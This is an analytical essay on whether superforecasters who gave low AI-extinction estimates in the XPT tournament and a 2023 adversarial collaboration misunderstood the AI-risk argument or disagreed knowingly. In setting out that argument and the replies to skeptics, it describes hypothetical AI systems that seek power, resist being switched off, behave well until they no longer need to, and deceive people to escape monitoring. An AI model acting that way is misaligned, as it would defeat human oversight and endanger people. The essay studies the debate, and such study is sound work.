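# Superforecasters' written objections to AI-risk arguments: misunderstanding or informed disagreement?

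## The tournaments and the argument forecasters were asked to judge

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over the next year or two. Since 2022, researchers have also asked them how likely artificial intelligence is to wipe out humanity by the end of the century. Their estimates have been far lower than those of people who study AI and other global dangers, by a factor of about eight in the best-known tournament, and they have explained their reasons in writing. Some of the people most worried about AI conclude from these reasons that the superforecasters never understood the argument they were rejecting, while other readers think they understood it well enough and were not persuaded.

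### Who superforecasters are

The term "superforecaster" comes from a competition that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, generally about geopolitical events more than a month and less than a year away. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) reports that about 2,800 volunteers signed up for the project and that Tetlock called the top sixty, about 2%, superforecasters.

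Each year the project put its top performers together in elite teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* describes those teams as staying accurate two years in a row, over hundreds of questions on a wide array of topics. The best sixty of 2,800 forecasters will include some who were lucky, and luck should fade the next year, but the teams' accuracy mostly held up. So the skill is real, at least on questions like the ones used to identify it.

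IARPA's organisers chose tournament questions where a reasonable answer lay somewhere between 10% and 90%. They scored forecasts with the original Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A forecaster who gives 70% to an event that then occurs scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. If two people put human extinction at 3% and 0.38%, and humanity survives, they score 0.0018 and 0.00003, a difference that noise would hide in any real competition. The score used to identify superforecasters can therefore hardly separate the two positions in the AI dispute, so their record offers little evidence either way on whether their skill carries over to such questions.

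### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock later set up the Forecasting Research Institute with the economist Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg. From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which had 169 forecasters, according to the tournament's report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023). In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said the institute ran the tournament because the philosopher Toby Ord had just published a table of his own guesses about humanity's chances, which people were citing widely, and nobody had systematically asked a large group the same questions with the same definitions.

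The tournament's report counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the 169. It divides the experts by field: 32 on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risk, 12 on nuclear risk and 9 on climate. Hadshar's post on the AI results, written with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the field figures add up to 80, so the post has probably swapped the totals. The views on AI that the tournament's results attribute to "domain experts" come from about thirty people.

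The thirty experts were also not a random sample. About 42% of all the experts said they had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts also dropped out more often than superforecasters (51% against 19%), as one reader noted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023).

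The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the last stage each team saw other teams' forecasts and could update once more. At every stage participants explained their probabilities in written rationales, and each team also wrote a rationale summarising its members' main arguments. Karger puts the total length of the rationales at more than five million words.

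Nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, so the tournament rewarded other things. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, lists three: arguments that persuaded other participants, correct forecasts of smaller events on the way to a disaster, and correct guesses about what other participants would say (called reciprocal scoring). The prize for persuasion makes the rationales worth studying, because it gave forecasters a reason to spell out good arguments that survey respondents lack.

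The rationales are still limited as evidence of what any forecaster understood. A team summary that begins "some members think" cannot be matched to a particular person and that person's probability. The institute's published accounts of the rationales are also filtered, as Karger himself points out, because research assistants condensed millions of words to produce them. A silly sentence in a rationale therefore shows only that somebody on a team was willing to write it, not that the median forecast depended on it. Forecasters also had limited attention to give each question. Peter McCluskey, a participating superforecaster who worries about AI more than most of them, complained in remarks quoted by Alexander that the tournament spread persuasion over 59 questions when a handful of central disagreements deserved the time.

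### What the forecasters said

The organisers asked about two levels of disaster, catastrophe and extinction. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Alexander notes that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed perhaps a fifth of humanity, but over decades, so it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would count. Extinction meant the human population falling below 5,000.

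| Outcome by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median domain expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Asteroids and other non-human causes bring extinction | about 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

In the asteroid row, experts and superforecasters agreed. If experts inflated every danger, or superforecasters underestimated every small probability, the two groups should have disagreed there too. They disagreed about risks that have no long record of past cases to count, and AI is the clearest example.

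Most of the gap between superforecasters and experts is over whether AI causes any catastrophe at all. The superforecasters' median for extinction is about 18% of their median for catastrophe, and the experts' is 25% of theirs. These ratios are a rough guide, because medians don't divide as neatly as one person's probabilities would. They give only weak support to the idea that the superforecasters' extinction figure is low because they think AI might do terrible damage but could never kill everyone.

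It is unclear how reliable estimates this small are. Karger says researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. In a separate survey of the public, the institute found that asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. A member of its staff expected a weaker effect among the tournament's participants, who had either settled views or more practice with probability. That seems right, but nobody had checked, and even a much weaker effect would still matter.

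Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account, that four months of discussion did not materially move either side. They suspect that people looked for confirmation of their views as the prospect of embarrassing feedback receded. The evidence they cite concerns the worried side. Strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the far future but not the near one, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. Misjudging people's forecasts is different from misunderstanding their arguments, but it is a reminder that the worried side might also be wrong about the skeptics.

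Events have not settled the disagreement between experts and superforecasters. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 of 172 questions with known outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

### The argument, step by step

The argument that AI could cause human extinction has many versions. Alexander's has three steps: human-level AI arrives by 2100, it is misaligned and wants to kill all humans, and it succeeds. This version is convenient, but its middle step is stronger than the usual argument needs, because most people who make the argument do not think the AI has to want anyone dead. In the fuller version below, each premise is conditional on the ones before it.

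1. People build AI systems that outperform humans at the kinds of work that bring power, such as science, engineering, planning and persuasion, and they put those systems to use.
2. Some of these systems have goals that nobody intended.
3. Those systems seek power, because power helps with almost any goal.
4. People fail to stop them.
5. The result is human extinction, or a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control over what happens to them.

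The AI in premise 1 is usually called AGI, artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI that can do most of what human minds do. The studies defined it differently, so two people who each predict "AGI by 2070" can mean quite different systems. One XPT question depended on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. A survey after the tournament counted any scenario in which cheap AI can fully substitute for human labour, or transforms the world as profoundly as that would. A later project, in 2023, defined it as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains.

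The survey after the tournament also gives a rough test of how much of the disagreement is about premise 1. Among those who answered, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.225%, or 1% if AGI arrives by 2070. For the AI experts, only 21 to 23 of whom replied, the figures were 2% and 6%. Assuming AGI arrives by 2070 narrows the gap between the groups from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of the disagreement is about later premises.

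Premise 2 describes misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The same thing happens among people when someone rewards a stand-in for what they want. For example, a manager who wants customers' problems solved might pay call-centre staff by the number of calls they finish, and get short calls and angry customers. The staff are competently doing what the pay scheme rewards, without any malice. Developers shape AI systems through something like a pay scheme, and the worry is that a very capable system would pursue the stand-in just as competently, on a much larger scale, regardless of what its developers meant.

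Premise 3 rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means. For example, three people who want to open a bakery, sail round the world, and retire at fifty would all start by saving money, and all would resist being locked up, because none of them could get what they want from a cell. The argument holds that AI systems would similarly tend to seek computing power and influence and to resist being switched off. They could come into conflict with people without being hostile, because people are in the way, control something useful, or might switch them off.

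Premise 4 concerns whether human institutions would notice the problem, agree that it is one, refuse to hand over control in the first place, and win a struggle if it came to that. A forecaster with no view about machine learning can have a well-founded opinion on this premise.

Premise 5 does not match what the tournament measured. The argument ends in extinction or permanent loss of control, while XPT participants gave probabilities for deaths. Someone could accept all five premises, expect machines to take control but let a few million people live, and honestly give a tiny probability of extinction. Some teams also counted routes to catastrophe that need no power-seeking machine, such as armed forces using AI in nuclear planning and starting a war by mistake. An XPT figure, whether high or low, is therefore an imperfect measure of whether a forecaster accepts the argument.

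Because the argument has five premises in a row, modest disagreements about each can also produce a large gap at the end. A forecaster who is two-thirds as confident as an expert at each step ends up with a final probability more than seven times lower, since (2/3)⁵ is about 0.13. That is nearly the whole difference between 3% and 0.38%, and it requires no misunderstanding. But a forecaster who completely misunderstood premise 3, set it near zero and agreed with the experts on the rest could reach the same final probability. Telling these two forecasters apart requires reading their written reasons.

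### The written objections

Most of those reasons appear in three bodies of writing. The largest is the XPT's team rationales from 2022, which cover every premise above, from whether current methods can produce AGI to whether anything could hunt down the last few thousand people on remote islands. The second comes from a 2023 collaboration, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes. In it, 11 AI skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking on video calls. The two sides ended nearly as far apart as they began. The third, also from 2023, comes from superforecasters working with Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project. They reviewed a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that sets out a six-premise version of the argument,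 and explained the probabilities they gave to its steps.

One objection in the XPT rationales is that nobody has a reason to give an AI control of nuclear weapons. Its author may have assumed that the danger depends on somebody handing the weapons over. If so, the objection misses premise 3, since a power-seeking system tries to get what it was not given. Or the author may know this and think that armed forces guard their arsenals too closely for any such attempt to work, which directly denies premise 4. The objection would be worded the same way in either case. With any written objection, the question is whether the forecaster missed the argument or rejected it.

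## The charge of misunderstanding and how to test it

Alexander thinks many of the forecasters did not grasp the argument for AI risk. In his July 2023 post on the tournament, he doubted that bad incentives explained much of their low numbers. He also saw no sign that the forecasters were stupid, because both groups gave sensible answers where there was plenty of past data, as with natural pandemics. He put the low numbers down to unfamiliarity instead. Many participants, he wrote, had hardly met arguments about AI extinction before, perhaps including some of the AI experts, who might work on something like robot arms. He doubted that even a smart person could take the subject in after a couple of months' discussion alongside a dozen other questions. He was not impressed by the objections he had heard, which were that AI won't understand causality and that recent progress is all hype.

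### Complaints from inside the tournament

Alexander relied heavily on McCluskey's account, which he called the strongest reason to stick with his own estimate of a 33% chance of extinction from AI. He still gave the forecasts some weight, lowering his estimate to between 20% and 25%.

McCluskey left the tournament thinking he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he had met there. He noticed nobody in either group with substantial expertise in machine learning, and he wondered whether most of the changes of mind came from people with little expertise persuading each other. Many superforecasters took the latest progress for the same sort of hype that had preceded earlier disappointments, and he found no way to get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His account doesn't settle whether their suspicion was right.

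McCluskey's account also contains evidence against the charge. He admits that he had spent so long on LessWrong, a forum where worry about AI is common, that he had mostly forgotten that smart people could think recent advances were hype. He had no explanation ready for them. He had the impression that the most general AI of 2022 could do around 10% of human thinking, up from under 1% a decade earlier, but he could not support it with solid evidence. A superforecaster who heard this and kept the same forecast understood the claim and gave it little weight because there was little evidence for it.

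McCluskey also met only a small fraction of the 169 participants. One superforecaster with a PhD in machine learning replied to Alexander's post and argued at length for a low probability.

Other participants complain more about effort than about ignorance. Damien Laird wrote that he had often had conversations in which both people learned something and changed their minds, but he wasn't sure any had happened in a comment thread, which is how the tournament's teams talked. He kept wanting to set up calls instead. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, another participant described slogging through teammates' notes, often written in a hurry, and waiting more than a week for feedback. By the time it came, this participant had forgotten nearly everything about the question.

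One participant said that only about a third of the group joined the discussion, and that one member believed humanity could not go extinct unless God decided to end the world. Another saw forecasters give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, and someone predict that fewer than 100 more people would ever live.

People with a grievance are more likely to post about a tournament, and teams varied. Another participant remembered detailed rationales and a lot of discussion of AI, but said it didn't change anyone's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute found that few minds changed even among the most active participants. If low effort were the main reason the groups kept disagreeing, the most active participants should have moved closer to agreement.

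The forecasts on nuclear war also count against the charge of misunderstanding. The median domain expert put the probability of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 at about seven times the superforecasters' figure, nearly the same ratio as for AI. Nobody claims that superforecasters, who specialise in geopolitics, have misunderstood the case that nuclear war is dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. So much of the gap on AI probably comes from something more general, such as how readily a person assigns probability to a disaster that has never happened. Superforecasters could still have misunderstood the AI argument, but their low estimate is weak evidence that they did.

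### The charge in reverse

A participant in both the XPT and the 2023 collaboration broadly agreed with McCluskey's criticism, but from the other side of the debate. The participant thought most of the concerned camp had only a surface understanding of machine learning and had not engaged with serious critics such as Quintin Pope, a researcher who argues that the way neural networks learn gives less cause for alarm than the standard argument implies. Pope wrote the essay the participant linked to in response to a 2023 interview, so people could have read it during the collaboration but not during the tournament.

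McCluskey's complaint is compatible with this one. If hardly anyone in the tournament knew much about machine learning, both sides were guessing about premises 1 and 2.

A second suspicion is that the briefing material anchored the experts. The organisers gave participants a list of earlier estimates of the risk from AI. One reader found that four of the seven were 5%, while the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The reader suspected that experts were subconsciously afraid to stray far from 5%, and that superforecasters were better at resisting its influence or at noticing that the estimates mostly came from one community. The experts' median for extinction was 3%, which is consistent with this explanation.

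The same result could also arise if the experts already agreed with the people who made the earlier estimates, because they came from similar circles. Another reader made this point and added that forecasts hardly moved during the tournament. Anchoring can also lower estimates. One participant, who put AI extinction at 22%, thought others had treated Ord's and Carlsmith's figures of around 10% as the extreme opinion and had not wanted to look even crazier. If so, the list may have lowered the estimates of the most worried people, and the real gap between the groups could be larger than the published one.

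The claim that the experts came from one social circle is better supported, since many of them had attended effective altruist meetups. An outsider can't easily tell whether members of a community studied AI and became worried, were worried and so studied AI, or picked up the worry from their friends. One reader suggested that the recruitment made this worse, because a busy academic who agrees to spend months debating existential risk with strangers is probably unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Superforecasters already belonged to a community where spending months on forecasting is normal. The reader proposed giving all participants a personality questionnaire and adding a comparison group of academics from unrelated fields.

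All of this concerns how the experts might have come to their beliefs, and a belief with a suspicious origin can still be true. Superforecasters who picked up their skepticism from newspaper headlines could also be right. Finding out whether either group understood the other's argument requires looking at what its members say about that argument.

### Ways of missing an argument and ways of rejecting it

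"They misunderstood" can mean at least four things.

- **The person never met the argument.** They haven't come across some premise, or the reason for it, so their objection doesn't address it. One participant asked AI experts at a conference about extinction, and heard that if there were a problem, people would simply turn the system off. Premise 3 is the usual answer to this. Somebody who has met that answer would normally mention it, if only to say why it fails.
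- **The person misstates the argument.** They have met it, but their version differs from the defenders' version in a way that changes what would refute it. A software engineer who took part in the XPT lowered his estimate from 3% to between 2% and 2.5% after seeing what language models could do. He took the argument to assume that capable AI must come in the form of agents with dangerous goals, and language models seemed to show otherwise. But the argument only needs some capable systems to be like that.
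- **The person rebuts a claim the argument doesn't contain.** Their objection may well be true, but the conclusion would be just as likely if it were. Someone can recite all five premises correctly and still object that computers will never be conscious, which none of the premises requires.
- **The person answers a different question.** They understand the argument, but their probability is for another outcome, another date or another kind of AI. For example, someone asked about 2100 might reply that nobody could kill everyone with today's methods.

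One objection from the superforecaster with the PhD shows how hard it can be to apply these definitions. He objected that Alexander assumed perfect malevolence. The usual argument doesn't assume this, but Alexander's three-step version says that the AI wants to kill all humans, so the objection is a fair reply to Alexander. Before anyone accuses a forecaster of misunderstanding, they need to know which version the forecaster was answering.

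Critics of the superforecasters can also confuse one question with another, for example by treating the 0.38% forecast for extinction as an estimate of the chance that humans will permanently lose control.

Informed disagreement comes in two kinds. In one, the person rejects a premise, or thinks it much less likely than its defenders do, but can state it and explain why people believe it. The superforecaster with the PhD also did this when he pointed out that personal computers took decades to show up in productivity statistics, and that AI can only take over jobs that society chooses to hand to it. If he is right, premise 1 is less likely, because it requires people to put powerful systems to use. So is premise 4, because slow adoption gives people time to notice trouble.

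In the other kind of disagreement, the person gives little weight to the whole form of argument, without claiming to know which premise is wrong. They might say that they have lived through half a dozen predicted ends of the world, and that clever arguments for dramatic conclusions have a poor record. One participant found it tedious to reword the same overall skepticism about extinction for roughly sixty questions. That sounds like this kind of disagreement, but it is hard to be sure because the participant dropped out early.

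Someone can also discount an argument they have never heard because doomsday predictions have a poor record. That may be a sensible way to forecast, since most people reasonably ignore most prophecies without studying them. But it isn't informed disagreement, and a defender of the argument can fairly ask the person to hear it first.

### Four tests

**Can the person restate the argument in a way its defenders accept?** The economist Bryan Caplan proposed an ideological Turing test, named after Alan Turing's test in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by their answers. In Caplan's version, someone answers questions while pretending to hold their opponents' view, and judges who hold that view try to spot the impostor. For AI risk, a skeptic would write the case for concern, and concerned people would try to pick it out from cases written by their own side. A later experiment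 gave skeptics a similar restatement test.

Passing the test rules out the claim that the person never encountered the argument, and makes it unlikely that they misstate it. It doesn't show that they thought about the argument when choosing their probability. Judges may also disagree about whether a summary is faithful, because people worried about AI disagree about what the argument is. Concerned participants should be tested too, by having them explain why a well-informed person would give a probability of 0.4%. Those who can't are in a poor position to say that the skeptics haven't listened.

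The tournament's reciprocal scoring was only distantly related to a test of understanding. Superforecasters guessed the experts' forecasts about as well as the experts themselves did, so they had a fair idea of how worried the experts were, though they could have known that without knowing the reasons.

An objection is beside the point if its truth would not make any premise less likely. The remark about consciousness fails this test, and the remark about slow adoption passes. "We would just turn it off" also passes, even if it is naive, because premise 4 would be much less likely if people could always do that.

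One way to test for misunderstanding is to see whether the objection survives a reply. The reply to "we would just turn it off" is that a capable system would expect this and try to prevent it, perhaps by behaving well until it no longer needed to. A person who has heard this reply might drop the objection, repeat it without addressing the reply, or revise it by arguing that a system which depends on power stations and the people who maintain them can't hide its preparations for long. The revised version is a serious objection to premise 4.

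It also matters whether someone's probability changes when they drop an objection. If it doesn't, the objection was probably not a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change their probability. This test needs people who reply quickly and ask follow-up questions, which Laird and others found missing.

**Do the person's conditional probabilities fit together?** Let A be the arrival of AGI by 2070, and E extinction caused by AI by 2100. Then

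P(E) = P(E | A) × P(A) + P(E | not A) × P(not A).

Since the last term can't be negative, P(A) can be no larger than P(E) / P(E | A). In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' medians were 0.225% for P(E) and 1% for P(E | A). A single person who held both could give AGI by 2070 a probability of at most 22.5%. But superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2100 at roughly 80%, by Alexander's reading of the results, so most of that probability would have to fall between 2070 and 2100. One reader called this the most damning part of the predictions.

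The experts' forecasts have the same problem, though. Their medians of 2% and 6% cap the probability of AGI by 2070 at 33%, yet they thought AGI by 2100 even more likely than the superforecasters did. If the mismatch shows confusion, both groups were confused. But it may not show confusion in either group, because medians come from different people and don't have to obey the formula. The survey also defined AGI differently from the tournament. People also like round numbers, and if the superforecasters who wrote 1% really meant 0.6%, the cap would rise from 22.5% to 37.5%.

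The survey's wording causes a further problem. It told people to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070 and asked for the probability of human extinction, without saying that AI had to be the cause. The institute treated the answers as estimates of extinction from AI, but the medians, 1% for superforecasters and 6% for domain experts, match those the two groups gave in the tournament for extinction from any cause. This could be a coincidence, or some respondents may have answered the question as written. If they did, nobody can tell how far the assumption of AGI raised their estimate of the danger from AI or narrowed the gap between the groups.

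A fair test of coherence therefore has to compare one person's answers to matching questions. Even then, it mostly catches carelessness. A forecaster who gives the same event a 5% chance by 2030 and a 3% chance by 2050 has made a mistake, but it might have nothing to do with how well they understand AI.

### The forecaster who doubted that AI could grasp causality

McCluskey's main success at persuasion illustrates how the tests work. He was arguing with someone who thought it was a big mystery how an AI could ever understand causality. This objection bears on premise 1, because a system that can't tell causes from coincidences would be bad at science and planning, and so unlikely to outperform people at the work that brings power.

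McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical language for cause and effect. For example, a barometer's needle falls before a storm, so a falling needle is good evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. A machine that only learns which things go together can't distinguish evidence of a storm from a cause of one. Pearl's method starts from a diagram with arrows, in which air pressure affects both the needle and the weather, and the needle affects neither. To work out what happens if someone pushes the needle, the machine deletes the arrow from air pressure to the needle, because the person's hand now determines where the needle points. No path then connects the needle to the storm, so the machine correctly predicts that pushing it won't change the weather.

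After this, the forecaster could imagine that the problem might be solvable. So he had apparently not come across an important piece of work, and his original objection no longer held after the reply. This was one of the two objections that had not impressed Alexander, and so far the case supports Alexander's view.

But the reply was weaker than it looks. As a reader of Alexander's post pointed out, Pearl's method works well once someone supplies the diagram, but nobody had found a fully satisfactory way for a machine to learn the diagram from raw data. The forecaster could have repaired his objection by asking where the AI would get its diagram, a harder question that Pearl's work doesn't fully answer.

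McCluskey guessed that the forecaster had other doubts he hadn't yet described, and he seems to have been right. Someone who identified himself as that forecaster replied to Alexander's post in 2023. By then he had also taken part in the 2023 collaboration, and he was still a skeptic. He listed about a dozen things that would have to happen before AI could wipe out humanity, and causality was not one of them. They included the development of superintelligence, advances in robotics, political and military acceptance, a failure of monitoring, and a method of killing too fast or too powerful to resist.

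He then offered a simple way to see the disagreement. If each step has a probability of 90%, the chance that all twelve happen is 0.9¹², or about 28%. If each has a probability of 70%, the chance is 0.7¹², or about 1.4%. These are close to the 30% and 1% that he took to be typical of the two sides. He admitted that this was a simplification and that some steps become likelier once others have happened. This matters because multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

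He also wrote that an AI which escaped monitoring would probably have to be deceiving people, and would therefore be malicious. Most defenders would say that this misstates the argument, because a system can deceive people when deception is useful, without wishing them any harm. So he had missed some relevant work on causality and probably misstated the argument about malice, but he disagreed knowingly about robotics, infrastructure and politics. His probability was not low because of the objection that made him look uninformed.

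### What the rationales can't show

Most forecasters can't be judged this closely, because few of them explained themselves afterwards and the team summaries don't show who thought what. Some members wrote almost nothing, and one participant recalled that many questions had only two or three people answering them. A biology expert said that on the AI questions he had gone with what everyone else was predicting, since he had little to contribute. His forecasts count as an expert's, but they don't show whether he understood the argument.

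The summaries contain mistakes as well. One team listed, among its reasons for lower forecasts, the possibility that an AI would cool the planet to suit its servers and leave it uninhabitable for people. That is a reason for a higher forecast. A critic could quote it as proof that superforecasters were confused, but someone probably just put it under the wrong heading.

The prize for persuasion also gave participants a reason to write arguments that seemed persuasive, which may not have been the ones that convinced them. Someone whose real reason was a general distrust of apocalyptic predictions might have written instead that uncontacted tribes would survive, because that is easier to argue about.

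A forecaster can sincerely give a bad reason for a sound judgement. Suppose a man turns down an investment promising 20% a month because he doesn't like the salesman's shoes. His reason is silly, but he has probably avoided a fraud, and he may have reacted to something he couldn't put into words. Superforecasters have a good record of accurate forecasts, but nobody selected them for their ability to explain those forecasts. So a poor rationale is only modest evidence against the forecast. It would be much stronger evidence if the forecaster also changed the number after someone corrected the mistake.

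## Whether skeptics could state the other side's arguments

The Forecasting Research Institute set up its 2023 collaboration partly to check the complaint that XPT forecasters had never properly taken in the arguments they rejected. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) quotes Alexander and McCluskey as making this complaint. If it was right, the researchers reasoned, skeptics who spent long enough with the case for concern should move closer to it. At the end, the researchers also asked people on each side to list the other side's best arguments. Every participant had an alias, starting with A to K for skeptics and P to Z for concerned participants, so a reader can often match an argument to a person.

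### Eight weeks of argument

To find skeptics, the institute looked for XPT participants who had put AI extinction by 2100 below 1%, seemed collaborative, and had written rationales that impressed the organisers or other participants. Nine superforecasters and two domain experts joined. For the other side, the organisers wanted people likely to put existential catastrophe from AI above 10%. They began with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Several of the eleven who joined had good public records on short-run forecasts, so the skeptics were not the only skilled forecasters.

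Both groups were probably hard to persuade, since the skeptics had already taken part in the XPT without being persuaded and many of the concerned participants worked on AI safety professionally. But the XPT had changed few minds, so recruiting skeptics it hadn't persuaded probably didn't exclude many who were open to persuasion.

Before the project began in April 2023, the organisers asked the skeptics to read *Most Important Century*, an essay series by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and other material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most also attended three one-hour question sessions with AI-risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no matching reading list for the concerned participants. The project is therefore a better test of Alexander's complaint about the skeptics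 than of the same complaint about the concerned participants.

Most of the discussion took place on an online forum, where moderators started threads on the main disagreements and stepped in when exchanges turned combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-on-one video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. Staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls and asked follow-up questions. These calls were much closer than a comment thread to what Laird had wanted from the XPT.

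The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, the paid maximum over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Some of that time went to forecasting the proposed cruxes, but the 33 quick forecasts and four longer ones would have taken under ten hours at the recommended pace. The skeptics could have spent most of their time reading, writing and arguing, so it's hard to claim that they lacked exposure to the argument.

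### How far the forecasts moved

Participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as human extinction or a collapse that kept either world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. A future in which machines took control but most people survived would not count.

| Forecast of existential catastrophe | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
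|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. Another skeptic raised a forecast, but only to correct a typo. The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it isn't clear that the group became more worried. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised one, though three of them cited new attention to AI from governments and the public rather than skeptics' arguments. The concerned median was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and about 167 times at the end.

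The medians also don't show how much people on the same side differed. By the end, the most worried skeptic was at 2% and the least worried concerned participant was at 2.4%. These two were far closer than the most worried skeptic was to the least worried, who was at 0.0001%. The lowest forecast at the start, one in a billion, is tens of thousands of times smaller than the XPT's medians for extinction by asteroids and other non-human causes. It would take a very good argument to justify that number. Whoever gave it raised it at least a thousandfold by the end, but this may have been the person with the typo.

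Some of the changes in forecasts may reflect how participants defined existential catastrophe more than how dangerous they thought AI was. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after shifting some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover. Similarly, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong found the focus on extinction confusing because they roughly shared the concerned group's views but thought extinction about five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI.

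Even so, participants' beliefs changed little over the eight weeks. Rosenberg, Karger and six colleagues published the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, with a subtitle that referred to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, where the 2024 version had "potential and pitfalls". People in such projects often keep their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents. About 34% of answers were that somebody had updated their beliefs, 24% that nobody had, and 41% that it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run new studies with their opponents. The participants in the AI study had mostly each other's arguments to go on, which are weaker evidence about what AI will do than a new experiment would be.

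### Each side's version of both cases

In the final survey, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for each side's three best arguments. The two tables below list the headings under which they grouped the answers. Alignment means preventing misalignment, and a base rate is how often similar things have happened before.

**The case for higher risk**

| As concerned participants put it | As skeptics put it |
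|---|---|
| Survival would require many things to go right, and many of them seem unlikely | Missing |
| Base rates are hard to use for transformative technologies | Base rates are hard to use in unprecedented situations |
| Progress is fast and on a steep path | Progress has been very fast, often faster than predicted |
| Instrumental convergence is likely | Instrumental convergence may be likely |
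| Alignment is a hard problem that nobody knows how to solve | Alignment is a technically difficult problem |
| Short-term incentives may make AI companies and others careless | Incentives may make AI developers less cautious |
| Missing | Powerful and poorly understood technology is inherently risky |
| Mentioned much less often | Extremely dangerous possibilities call for great caution, even if they are unlikely |

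**The case for lower risk**

| As skeptics put it | As concerned participants put it |
|---|---|
| Many different things would have to go wrong in a short time | Several things, many of them unprecedented, would all have to go wrong |
| Killing everyone is hard, even for an AI that kills many people | Killing everyone is hard, even if killing many people isn't |
| Theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples | The arguments for risk are mostly theoretical, with little evidence behind them |
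| People will probably solve alignment and control | People may be able to stop dangerous AI, as they have controlled other dangerous technologies |
| There is too little evidence that AI will want to harm large numbers of people | Missing |
| 2100 is too soon for AI this dangerous | Missing |

By these headings, the skeptics matched five of the concerned participants' six points, and the concerned participants matched four of the skeptics' six. If more matches mean better understanding, the skeptics did slightly better. But the gaps in the second table are smaller than they look, because they partly reflect how the researchers sorted the answers. Zoe, a concerned participant, wrote that killing everyone probably requires an AI that actively wants to, which is close to the skeptics' point about motives. Quentin, also concerned, thought the skeptics' most helpful point was how long it might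 take to integrate AI into the economy.

### The argument the skeptics left out

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the skeptics' version of the concerned participants' arguments omits the first point on the concerned participants' own list. The skeptics' strongest theme was that extinction requires a long series of things to go wrong. The missing argument is that survival requires a series of things to go right. If survival depends on four things, such as solving alignment and persuading every developer to use the solution, and each has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, then the chance of survival is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That leaves about a 34% chance of failure, even though each step is likely to succeed.

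Teshi, a concerned participant, wrote on the forum that skeptics ask what would have to happen for humans to go extinct and multiply the probabilities, while many concerned people ask what would have to happen for humans *not* to go extinct and multiply those. Someone who reasons the second way disagrees with skeptics about which outcome requires a series of events, not just about how likely each event is.

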